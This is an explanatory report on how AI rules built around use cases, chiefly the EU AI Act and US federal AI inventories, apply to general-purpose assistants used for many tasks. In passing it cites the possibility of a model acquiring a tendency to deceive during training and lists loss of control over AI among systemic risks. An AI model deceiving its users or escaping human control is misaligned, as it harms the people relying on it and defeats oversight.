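# What counts as a single use case when one AI model does everything

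## Why AI rules are written around use cases, and where one assistant does not fit

Organisations increasingly have to list the artificial intelligence (AI) they use, assess its risks and name someone responsible for it. Most of the rules that require this apply to a use case, which is a specific purpose for which an organisation uses AI in a specific setting. Sorting job applications at a hospital is one use case, and forecasting how many beds the same hospital will need is another. This approach suits software that does one job, but users can direct a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, to almost any task that involves text. A single approval can give it to thousands of employees, who then decide what to do with it. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have responded in different ways, mainly by choosing different units to count, classify and attach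 duties to.

### A tool with one purpose

Suppose a city council buys a program that ranks CVs. The program contains a model, which is trained software that produces an output from an input, here a score from a CV. The supplier has added a page for uploading applications, a form for the requirements of the post and a ranked list for the recruiter's screen. The model and these additions together form an AI system, which is the product the council buys. The use case is ranking applicants for the council's vacancies. Its owner, the named person or body answerable for it, might be the head of recruitment.

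The line between an AI model and an AI system is not fully settled. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a closely related term, and 43 of an AI model. They define a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement in which a computer applies them), and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface. The distinction matters when a law gives model makers and system makers different duties. In a Chinese case they discuss, over an app called AlienChat, the court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material and did not fault the underlying model, because it found that system-level components had elicited the output.

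The CV program is one model in one system with one use, so nobody has to decide what counts as a single use case. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual situation before foundation models, the large models that serve many purposes. Developers gathered data for one problem, such as whether to approve a loan or whether an image shows a cancerous cell, and trained a model on it, so that "Model and use were effectively one and the same." The paper applies "use case" to a whole domain, such as hiring and promotion, and "use" to a specific problem, such as analysing videos of interviews. Definitions can differ so much that a register of domains could hold one entry where a register of specific problems holds twenty.

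Long before AI, regulators asked developers what their products were for. *AI Model Registries* (2024) cites official registers of medical devices, pesticides, clinical trials and chemicals, all of which require this information. Officials can use it to judge the likely harm and regulate low-risk products less strictly. The paper acknowledges that "defining use cases can be complex for AI".

### From naming a use to retiring it

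The first step in applying a use-case rule is to name the use. US federal agencies do this in a yearly inventory of their AI. According to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* (2025), agencies must state what problem the AI should solve, how far along its development is, whether they built or bought it, and whether it involves personal information. The council's entry in such an inventory would read "ranking applicants for council vacancies".

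Once the use has a name, someone can classify its risk. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the popularity of this approach to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers thought that heavy regulation was holding industry back and wanted to focus effort where it was most needed. Drawing on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry lists five tasks that every such regime involves: deciding who or what is at risk, setting a tolerable level of risk, assessing the risk, putting it in a category, and tying the category to institutions and resources. For public bodies, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends sorting each use case by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and the reversibility of an error. The CV program's errors are hard to reverse because an applicant it wrongly ranks last may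 never learn of the mistake, and the job will have gone to someone else by the time anyone notices.

The remaining steps depend on the class. The organisation appoints an owner, who tests the system before use, monitors it afterwards and retires it when it is no longer useful. The most work is required for uses that the US government calls high-impact, broadly those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), lists the safeguards: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a route of appeal, and consultation with users and the public. The council's head of recruitment could manage all of this. The program has a fixed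 task, so the council can test it on last year's applications. It also has a known group of users, whom the council can train, and a contract that the council can end if the scores start to drift.

### Regulating uses or regulating models

The argument for writing rules around uses is that harm depends on what someone decides and whom the decision affects. Piorkowski and colleagues observe that a model that occasionally produces a false summary may pose little risk to someone summarising a film review for personal interest, but a high risk to someone summarising a legal contract. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, the sending of messages that trick people into opening a harmful link. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to.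 A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Safety engineers have long assessed systems in context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess against particular road layouts, speed limits and weather.

Perault (2025) also makes a commercial argument for regulating use in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Perault points out that no single law regulates how companies build computers, although people who commit crimes with them are liable. US state legislators seem to favor regulating use too. Roughly three-quarters of the state AI bills examined in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* deal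 with uses. However, a law can look like a rule about use and still affect development. For example, a fraud law that makes developers share the liability forces them to change how they build the model.

Users cannot prevent some dangers, though. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of a model that develops a tendency to deceive during training. Its users can do little to detect this and may be the ones harmed, so regulating them would achieve little. This is the most serious objection to regulating AI by use. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that legislators cannot foresee what people will do with models that keep gaining abilities. Laws that try to cover every use also become too broad. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, defined a decision so broadly that, on their reading, an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise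 a job on social media.

There is also a case for regulating the model itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats two classes of risk as inherent in advanced general-purpose capability and absent from narrow systems: loss of human control over AI, and substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike a CV-ranking program, a general-purpose model may be able to give such help, and if it can, it remains dangerous even when most of its customers use it only to write meeting minutes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about scale. If AI systems commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, rules that cover only uses would require the police to pursue each fraud separately and might not reach the developer of the underlying model.

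The best argument for writing AI rules around use cases is that nobody can examine a model for everything it might do. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls the attempt "practically impossible", since a model may later work with tools that did not exist when a regulator certified it. A rule for models also needs a test of which models it covers, and such tests quickly become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o1-mini was almost certainly below that threshold, yet could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics. They would rather regulate companies, with duties that begin at a level of spending such as $1 billion a year on advanced AI research.

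The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers should train models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, whatever the user's purpose, and *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to them, accepts that some safeguards belong with the system or the place of deployment. For a council or a benefits office, the argument from use is stronger, because no test of a model can show whether an official will follow its advice about a particular claimant. But this is true only while someone can say what the uses are.

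### Where a general-purpose assistant breaks the steps

Users decide what to do with an assistant after it has been approved. FedScoop wrote that US agencies giving chatbots directly to staff "may allow employees to find their own use cases for the technology". Staff at the VA did so with two general-purpose chat tools the department gave them, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA OIG examined 135 prompts (instructions to the assistant) that staff had shared through an internal application and found that 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. Meanwhile, the VA was piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a single-purpose product that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. The VA classed the scribe as high-impact, which made it subject to the safeguards for that category, but did not class the chat tools that way.

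VA leaders defended the difference by comparing the chat tools to search engines and stressing each user's responsibility. VA OIG called the analogy flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record. Staff volunteered the prompts, so the sample cannot show how common clinical use was. It does show that similar work was treated differently depending on whether the product had a declared clinical purpose.

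New uses also appear without any event that would restart the steps. A purchase contract or a release notice for a new version can prompt someone to open a new entry, but typing a different request does not. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The state information commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (OVIC, 2024) found that the court report presented a doll connected with the reported abuse as a sign that the parents provided "age-appropriate toys". The error did not change the outcome of the case. The worker needed only a website to use ChatGPT, and the use came to light because a legal officer noticed deficiencies in the finished report.

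No one person knows all the uses, either. Nearly 900 of the Victorian department's employees had visited the ChatGPT site within six months, and OVIC concluded that the department had "almost no visibility" of how staff were using such tools. VA OIG found "no means to measure" how widely staff used the chat tools for clinical work. It also searched the VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. This is poor evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and nobody could tell afterwards which records staff had written with a chat tool.

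An owner in this position cannot test or monitor a particular use, and can end one only by taking the tool away from somebody. To stop the dangerous use, OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for all child protection staff, which also ended their harmless uses.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a white paper from the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, attributes the problem to the risk categories themselves. According to Paz, regulators who use labels such as "high-risk" and "low-risk" assume that they can list the risks in advance, that they can draw meaningful boundaries around a system, and that the system behaves in much the same way across contexts. In practice, organisations repurpose and recombine their systems. A model that is low-risk in isolation can then produce high-risk outcomes inside a longer chain of decisions, and a company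 can split or rename a high-risk system to escape a threshold without making it safer.

Paz proposes that regulators map the people, incentives and decisions around a system and test rules in simulations before adopting them. Paz's criticism of the old assumptions fits assistants closely, perhaps more closely than it fits AI in general. Paz allows that those assumptions hold reasonably well where causes and effects are stable, and a CV program inside a fixed recruitment procedure comes fairly close to that. The proposal is harder to apply because the argument is theoretical, and an official filling in a register would still have to decide how many entries the assistant needs.

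### One assistant, five tasks

An invented case makes it possible to compare the answers that different regimes give. A public body provides one assistant to 10,000 employees. Its IT department approves the product as an aid to office work and signs one contract for everybody. Within a few months, staff are using it to do the following:

1. summarise reports
2. draft letters
3. write code
4. rank job applicants
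5. get advice on whether to refuse benefit claims

The model, the system and the contract are the same for every task, but the stakes differ greatly. A clumsy letter may need a second draft, while bad advice in task 5 can cost a claimant their income. Task 4 is the same job the council bought its CV program to do, but here a recruiter pastes in forty applications and asks for the best ten, and none of the steps has been taken. Regimes can differ in how strictly they treat this. The US government's personnel agency considers AI that supports the evaluation of applicants usually not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The tasks also overlap. An official who asks for a summary of a claimant's file is doing task 1, but if the summary omits a medical letter, it may decide the claim as much as advice would.

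Five questions bring out how a regime handles the case:

1. What is the unit?
2. Who draws its boundary?
3. Who owns it?
4. What event creates a new one?
5. What happens to tasks 4 and 5?

For the council's CV program, the first four questions are easy to answer. The unit is the program as the council uses it in recruitment. The council and the supplier draw the boundary when they agree what the program is for, the head of recruitment owns it, and a new purchase or purpose creates another unit. For the assistant, the answers depend almost entirely on the second question, who draws the boundary. If the IT department draws it, it will probably be around the product the department approved, and tasks 4 and 5 will be recorded together under a single entry for office work. If the users draw it, a benefits officer has to recognise that the question they are about to type is a new use case and report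 it before asking.

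## The EU AI Act: a system, its intended purpose, and a separate tier for models

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, the company that supplies a product largely determines what counts as a single use case by describing what the product is for. The Act applies in all 27 member states and to companies elsewhere that sell there. Most of its duties concern AI systems, and how strict they are depends on the system's intended purpose, the use its supplier states in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. A separate chapter covers the models inside such systems, whatever people use them for.

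The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its proposal only sorted systems by risk. The European Parliament and the member states' governments added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The Act now regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

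The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk, although officials often speak of use cases. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, for example, applies the term to "AI use cases" that can pose serious risks. The difference hardly matters for a CV-screening program, which has one use, but it matters a great deal for an assistant, because a single listed use can make the whole product high-risk, even for people who only use it to summarise reports.

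### From a system to a risk class

Classification starts with whether a product is an AI system, which must infer from its input how to generate an output, such as a prediction, a text, a recommendation or a decision. The council's CV program and the assistant with 10,000 users both do this. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system professionally. The public body in the shared example is a deployer if it buys a finished assistant. If it had an assistant built on a company's model and gave it a name of its own, it would be the provider, and its user guide would help determine the assistant's intended purpose.

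Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions that the provider specifies in its documents. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside that purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. If a council manager ran the CV program on existing staff to decide whom to make redundant, that would be misuse the supplier could have foreseen. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both proper use and such misuse. But foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk, so a provider has good reason to describe the purpose narrowly.

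The provider then compares the purpose with two annexes. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and matters mainly for AI that serves as a safety component. Annex III, which matters more for office work, lists particular uses in eight areas, ranging from biometrics to the administration of justice. Uses not on the list do not count, although the Commission can add to it. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruitment, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. These are tasks 4 and 5 in the shared example. Summarising reports, drafting letters and writing code are not on the list.

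The European Commission set out its reading of these provisions in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation on 19 May 2026. A provider must classify its system before putting it on the market, so the class does not depend on whether anyone has yet used the system for a listed purpose. The Commission says that human review does not lower the class either, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A supplier of software that ranks job applicants therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class by arguing that a recruiter always makes the final choice.

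A provider whose system is on the list can still avoid the high-risk class under Article 6(3). The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) sets out four grounds, any one of which is enough: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment that a person then carries out. In every case, the system must not materially influence the outcome. In recruitment, the exemption covers tools that put CV data into a standard format, detect duplicates or schedule interviews, but usually not tools that filter, score or rank candidates.

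The exemption also does not apply to any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their data to evaluate personal aspects such as their performance at work or economic situation. Task 4 is therefore almost certainly not exempt, and task 5 probably is not either. A supplier cannot get around the rules by splitting a product into modules that look harmless. If the modules' combined output influences a decision about an individual, the European Commission assesses them as one system. It applies the same approach to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

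The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn that this could lead to "risk hacking", in which companies choose a way of measuring risk that puts their system in a lower class. They note that the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance gives a method for calculating it. The main safeguard is that the provider must document its assessment, show it to the authorities on request and enter the exempt system in a public EU database.

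Legislators have since weakened the public part of that safeguard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026 to make it simpler to apply, removed two items from the database entry for exempt systems, including a short summary of the provider's reasons. An outsider can still look up which of the four grounds a provider relies on, but only the authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

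### When a broad description becomes the purpose

These steps work well for a provider that can say what its product is for, but the provider of an assistant would have to describe hundreds of uses. In paragraph 11 of its draft, the European Commission asks providers to describe the intended use unambiguously and, if they intend a system for a variety of contexts, to describe those too.

Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem the intended purpose to include those uses, and the system will be high-risk. This applies above all where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Ranking applicants and assessing benefit claims are plainly feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses of a capable assistant.

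An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material promotes the excluded use. If a company's terms forbid customers to use its assistant for hiring, but its website has a video of a recruiter using it to compare candidates, hiring remains part of the intended purpose under paragraph 12. To exclude it, the company would have to remove the video and state the limit "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. These include the contract, the terms of service and the usage policy, none of which Article 3(12) mentions. But the paragraph covers only how the company describes its product. It does not require the company to make the assistant refuse when a recruiter pastes in CVs, so an exclusion could satisfy the Commission even if recruiters can still use the assistant for hiring.

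DLA Piper reads paragraph 12 as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks the paragraph may set "a high bar" for rebutting that presumption. Many providers list human resources, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions as suitable uses for their products, and all of these relate to areas listed in Annex III.

A good argument for the presumption is that most of the duties for high-risk systems concern design, testing and documentation, which only the company that built the assistant can do properly. Without paragraph 12, that company could advertise the assistant for every use and leave the duties to customers who don't know how it works.

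The legal basis is weaker. Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider intends, but the Commission proposes to infer intention from the provider's silence. The Commission also uses foreseeability differently from the Act, which treats a foreseeable use outside the stated purpose as misuse. In paragraph 12, foreseeability helps bring a use within the purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on the Act's meaning, might not accept this interpretation.

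The presumption could also have a perverse effect. An assistant with no exclusions would be high-risk for recruitment, benefits, exam marking, credit scoring and asylum claims, and its provider would have to show that it was accurate enough for each. Most providers would probably find it cheaper to write a thorough exclusion, which would leave the duties with their customers or with nobody.

Law firms have described the draft differently. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* lists the treatment of general-purpose systems among the parts of the draft that can make the high-risk rules apply much more widely. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* says the Commission "resisted pressure to read the high-risk perimeter expansively". William Fry bases this on the Commission's general statements that classification should be proportionate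 and targeted, and on its refusal to stretch product-safety laws to new products. SRD's description fits assistants better. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by early December, so paragraph 12 could still change.

### When a customer becomes the provider

If a provider convincingly excludes high-risk uses, a customer who goes ahead with one anyway may fall under Article 25(1)(c). Under that article, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. Since it applies only to systems that were not already high-risk, it and paragraph 12 cover opposite cases. A customer who uses the assistant for recruitment remains a deployer if the provider's description already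 includes that use, but may become the provider if the description rules it out.

The new provider must set up risk management, write technical documentation, design human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original company is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. Regulation 2026/1744 specifies that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and it makes refusal punishable by a fine.

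However, a company owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such an exclusion also keeps the company's assistant out of the high-risk class. A customer who ignores the exclusion then has to document a system it did not build, on a model it cannot inspect. Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. This might give the customer some leverage, but a supplier that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign.

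It is harder to say whether a recruiter modifies the intended purpose by pasting in forty applications and asking for the best ten. DLA Piper's view suggests so. The firm argues that because the user determines the specific use of a multi-purpose system, the user, not the provider, defines its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense". On this view, the user may take on the provider's obligations if that use is high-risk.

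The Act's wording does not fit this view well. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose by the provider's documents, which a prompt does not change. If every use outside that purpose counted as a modification, the definition of misuse would also cover very little. And a provider must complete its conformity assessment before the system goes into service, but there is no time to do this between writing a prompt and sending it.

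But a strict reading of the definition would leave Article 25(1)(c) with no effect, because deployers never write the original provider's documents and so could never modify a purpose. Some act on the customer's side must therefore count. The most natural candidate is the organisation itself assigning the assistant a new task. For example, an HR department might write a standard ranking prompt and instruct every recruiter to use it, or set up a customised version of the assistant called "shortlisting helper". Either would look much like a provider's instructions for use.

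A single prompt that a recruiter enters against the organisation's rules is better understood as misuse. The Act defines a deployer as the person or body that uses a system under its authority, which in the shared example is the public body, and an employee who disobeys that body does not obviously change the system's purpose. Many real cases will fall in between. If half the recruiters rank applicants this way and their managers know and say nothing, the organisation has arguably adopted the use without deciding to, and there would be no date on which it became the provider.

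The European Commission may settle some of this in separate guidelines on Article 25, which it announced in a footnote to the May draft. The guidelines are meant to explain in more detail when a deployer or other third party takes over the provider's duties. An example about prompts would be more useful to public bodies than most of the examples in the present draft, because they could learn from it whether the prompts their staff type can make them providers.

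### The separate tier for models

These difficulties don't arise in the chapter on models, because its rules don't depend on purpose. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different systems. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with ten times that amount of computing does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech, because that is one narrow task.

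Providers of such models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build systems on the model, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that can spread widely through the products built on them. It presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first threshold and a tenth of the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. The Commission can also designate models below that level as posing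 systemic risk.

A customer can also become a provider in the model tier, but is unlikely to do so by accident. Under the 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Prompting never comes near that threshold, and neither does a little further training on an organisation's own documents. The system tier has no comparable measurable threshold for when a modification creates a new unit.

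It also has clearer rules on ownership. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025 as a way for model providers to comply, contains a commitment on who answers for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of that commitment, describes four responsibilities that a provider has to assign:

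- **Risk oversight** means supervising how the company manages systemic risk, which may fall to a committee of the board.
- **Risk ownership** means managing the risk itself. The Code gives this to executives whose own activities create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- **Risk support and monitoring** belongs to an executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer.
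- **Risk assurance** means checking that the other arrangements work, typically through internal audit.

The company must record this allocation in its safety framework, and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signing the Code does not prove compliance. As the European Parliament briefing notes, only an official European standard creates a legal presumption that a provider complies, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for these models.

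The head of research owns a different risk from the one the council's head of recruitment owned. The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A benefits officer following bad advice about one claimant is none of these. The Code therefore doesn't make anyone at the AI company the owner of that risk, however carefully the company has filled its four roles.

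### An assistant between the two tiers

Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a general-purpose AI model that can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. ChatGPT and the assistant in the shared example both fit this definition. But the Act has no chapter for such systems. The duties for models apply to the underlying model, and the duties for high-risk systems apply only if the assistant's intended purpose includes a listed use. If the provider has excluded those uses, it has few duties for the assistant beyond some transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI and marking generated content.

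Article 75 fills part of the gap by setting out who supervises such systems. As amended by Regulation 2026/1744, it gives the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, exclusive authority over a system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. OpenAI's ChatGPT meets this condition. An assistant that Microsoft built on OpenAI's model would not, because the two companies are separate, and national authorities would normally supervise it. Two similar assistants used for the same task can therefore fall under different authorities. The AI Office's exclusive authority has exceptions for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but not for recruitment or public benefits.

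The AI Office's exclusive authority covers providers, and deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. National authorities supervise all other deployers. If the assistant gave a benefits officer bad advice, the AI Office would investigate the company and a national authority would investigate the public body. A national authority that suspects the company of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. If the public body has become the provider under Article 25(1)(c), the system and the model probably no longer have the same provider, and the case would return to the national authority.

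Article 75(2), which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, suits a general-purpose assistant better. It requires national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose system that they have reason to think breaks the rules, if deployers can use it directly "for at least one purpose that is classified as high-risk". This test depends on what people can do with the system, whatever the provider intended. But meeting it only opens an investigation. The authorities can check the assistant against the requirements that apply to it, and there are few of those if the provider has kept it out of the high-risk class.

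### When the duties start

Public bodies do not yet have to comply with the high-risk rules. The rules for models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The delay also applies to Article 25, which is in the same part of the Act. The main reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

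Systems already on the market on the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption could last for years for a piece of machinery, but probably not for an assistant, because companies regularly replace the model inside. The Act does not make clear, however, whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

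### Tasks 4 and 5, with and without an exclusion

From December 2027, most of the five questions have fairly definite answers for the shared example. The unit is the whole assistant. The provider sets the assistant's boundary in its documents, and paragraph 12, if it survives, prevents the provider from setting it too much for its own convenience. A new unit arises when a provider puts a new system on the market or when a customer changes the purpose of an existing one. The Act gives duties to the company and the public body, but does not require either to name one person who answers for ranking applicants. What happens to tasks 4 and 5 depends on the exclusion.

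**Without a credible exclusion.** Suppose first that the provider sells the assistant as help "for every team in government" and includes a recruitment example in its sales material. Under paragraph 12, the assistant is high-risk. The provider must carry out the tests, write the documentation and register the system in the EU database. The public body, as deployer, must assign human oversight to trained people, keep the assistant's logs for at least six months and tell applicants and claimants that it uses AI in decisions about them. If it refuses a claim on the basis of the assistant's output, the claimant can demand an explanation of the assistant's role in the decision.

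The public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. It has to describe the procedures in which it will use the assistant, how often it will do so, and which groups of people this may affect. The assessment therefore requires the body to record use cases that were not distinguished at the level of the system. An honest assessment would have to describe shortlisting and benefit decisions separately, because they affect different people in different ways. The 2026 amendments require the AI Office to produce a questionnaire for these assessments, and its layout may influence how public bodies count their uses more than the Act's definitions do.

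This outcome protects applicants and claimants but is awkward for everyone else. Under Article 26(8), a public authority must not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU database. Read literally, this rule would stop the 10,000 employees from using an unregistered assistant to summarise a report, because the ban applies to the system rather than to the risky tasks. The Victorian order that blocked ChatGPT for child protection staff had the same effect on a smaller scale.

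Suppose the provider credibly excludes recruitment and benefit decisions, ruling them out in all its materials and showing no examples of either. The assistant is then not high-risk, and employees can use it to write letters and code without further formalities. If a recruiter uses it to rank forty applicants, or a benefits officer asks it whether to refuse a claim, the result depends on how one reads Article 25(1)(c).

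If this is only misuse, nobody has to meet the duties for high-risk systems. The claimant has no right under the Act to an explanation of what the assistant contributed, and has to rely on data protection, discrimination and administrative law. If it is a change of purpose, the public body becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment or benefits system. It would need documentation that the company is entitled to withhold, so in practice it could comply only by stopping the use, and it would first have to know what its recruiters and benefits officers were typing.

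The exclusion also has to cover more than the two obvious tasks, because a summary of a claimant's file can sway a decision as much as advice can. The European Commission's draft would exempt preparatory functions linked to a high-risk system only if they do not contribute to outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case, and its example is an application for essential public benefits. A provider that excludes "benefit decisions" but advertises case-file summaries may therefore not have excluded enough, and a public body that allows summaries but forbids advice may already be using the assistant for task 5.

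## US federal inventories: one scenario per entry, and a checklist for everyday assistants

In the US federal government, the agency that uses an assistant decides what it is for, whereas the EU's rules let the supplier define this first. Most civilian agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI use cases and mark the high-impact ones. Since 2025 they have reported twenty everyday tasks, such as drafting text and summarising reports, on a separate agency-wide checklist. Most of what 10,000 employees do with an assistant fits on that checklist, so an agency can report it truthfully without describing any particular use.

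### From an executive order to a yearly list

President Trump ordered the first inventories in December 2020, in Executive Order 13960. Congress then required them by law in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation act for 2023. President Biden expanded the risk questions under another order in 2023. According to GAO, Trump rescinded that order in January 2025 but kept the inventory.

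The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued the current rules in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum also requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and manage the risks of high-impact uses, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21*, an entry in a database of AI laws. OMB writes the detailed reporting instructions. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file inventories, and most basic and applied research is exempt.

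Compliance has been uneven from the start. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies and told 15 agencies to add missing information or bring their data into line with the guidance. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026. Its officials told GAO they could not determine why none had appeared earlier, because documentation was missing and the responsible staff had changed.

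### What "specific scenario" leaves open

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines an AI use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to further an agency's mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. This definition is older than the checklist for everyday assistants, since the Biden administration used the same words in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024).

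The word "specific" suggests a narrow unit, but OMB gives no test for telling one scenario from the next. The four verbs make this harder because they refer to different stages. An official who buys 10,000 licences for an assistant has procured AI in one scenario, and a recruiter who later ranks applicants with it has used AI in another. For the council's CV program, procurement and use would be the same scenario.

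OMB also does not say whether a different office makes a different scenario. If three offices use an assistant to answer complaints from the public, the agency could reasonably make one entry or three. OMB lets agencies report a use once when it occurs in many offices, but only for the tasks on the checklist. For other uses, it advises agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when they are unsure whether to report one, which may prevent an omission but does not settle how many entries to make.

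The entry form suits software with one job. It has fields for the AI system's outputs and the date the use case became operational. For an assistant, the output would be "text", and the only firm date would be the day the licences began. The waiver procedure uses a different unit. A chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a "specific covered AI application or component" after assessing the risks of both the system and its context.

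Agencies differ in what they count as one use case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI in the Federal Government* found that the Energy Department had entered an AI-assisted word processor three times in the 2024 inventory. The Council counts this as one use case and believes such entries inflate the government's total. It also counts only 100 to 110 unique uses among the Justice Department's 240 systems, since twelve of them read licence plates and nine transcribe audio or video.

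But the Council's figure depends on its choice to count each purpose once, however many bureaus share it. The drug enforcement and firearms agencies each have their own licence-plate reader. The two agencies may search different data for different suspects, and OMB's definition would allow two entries. The word processor is a better example of double counting, if its three entries described the same work.

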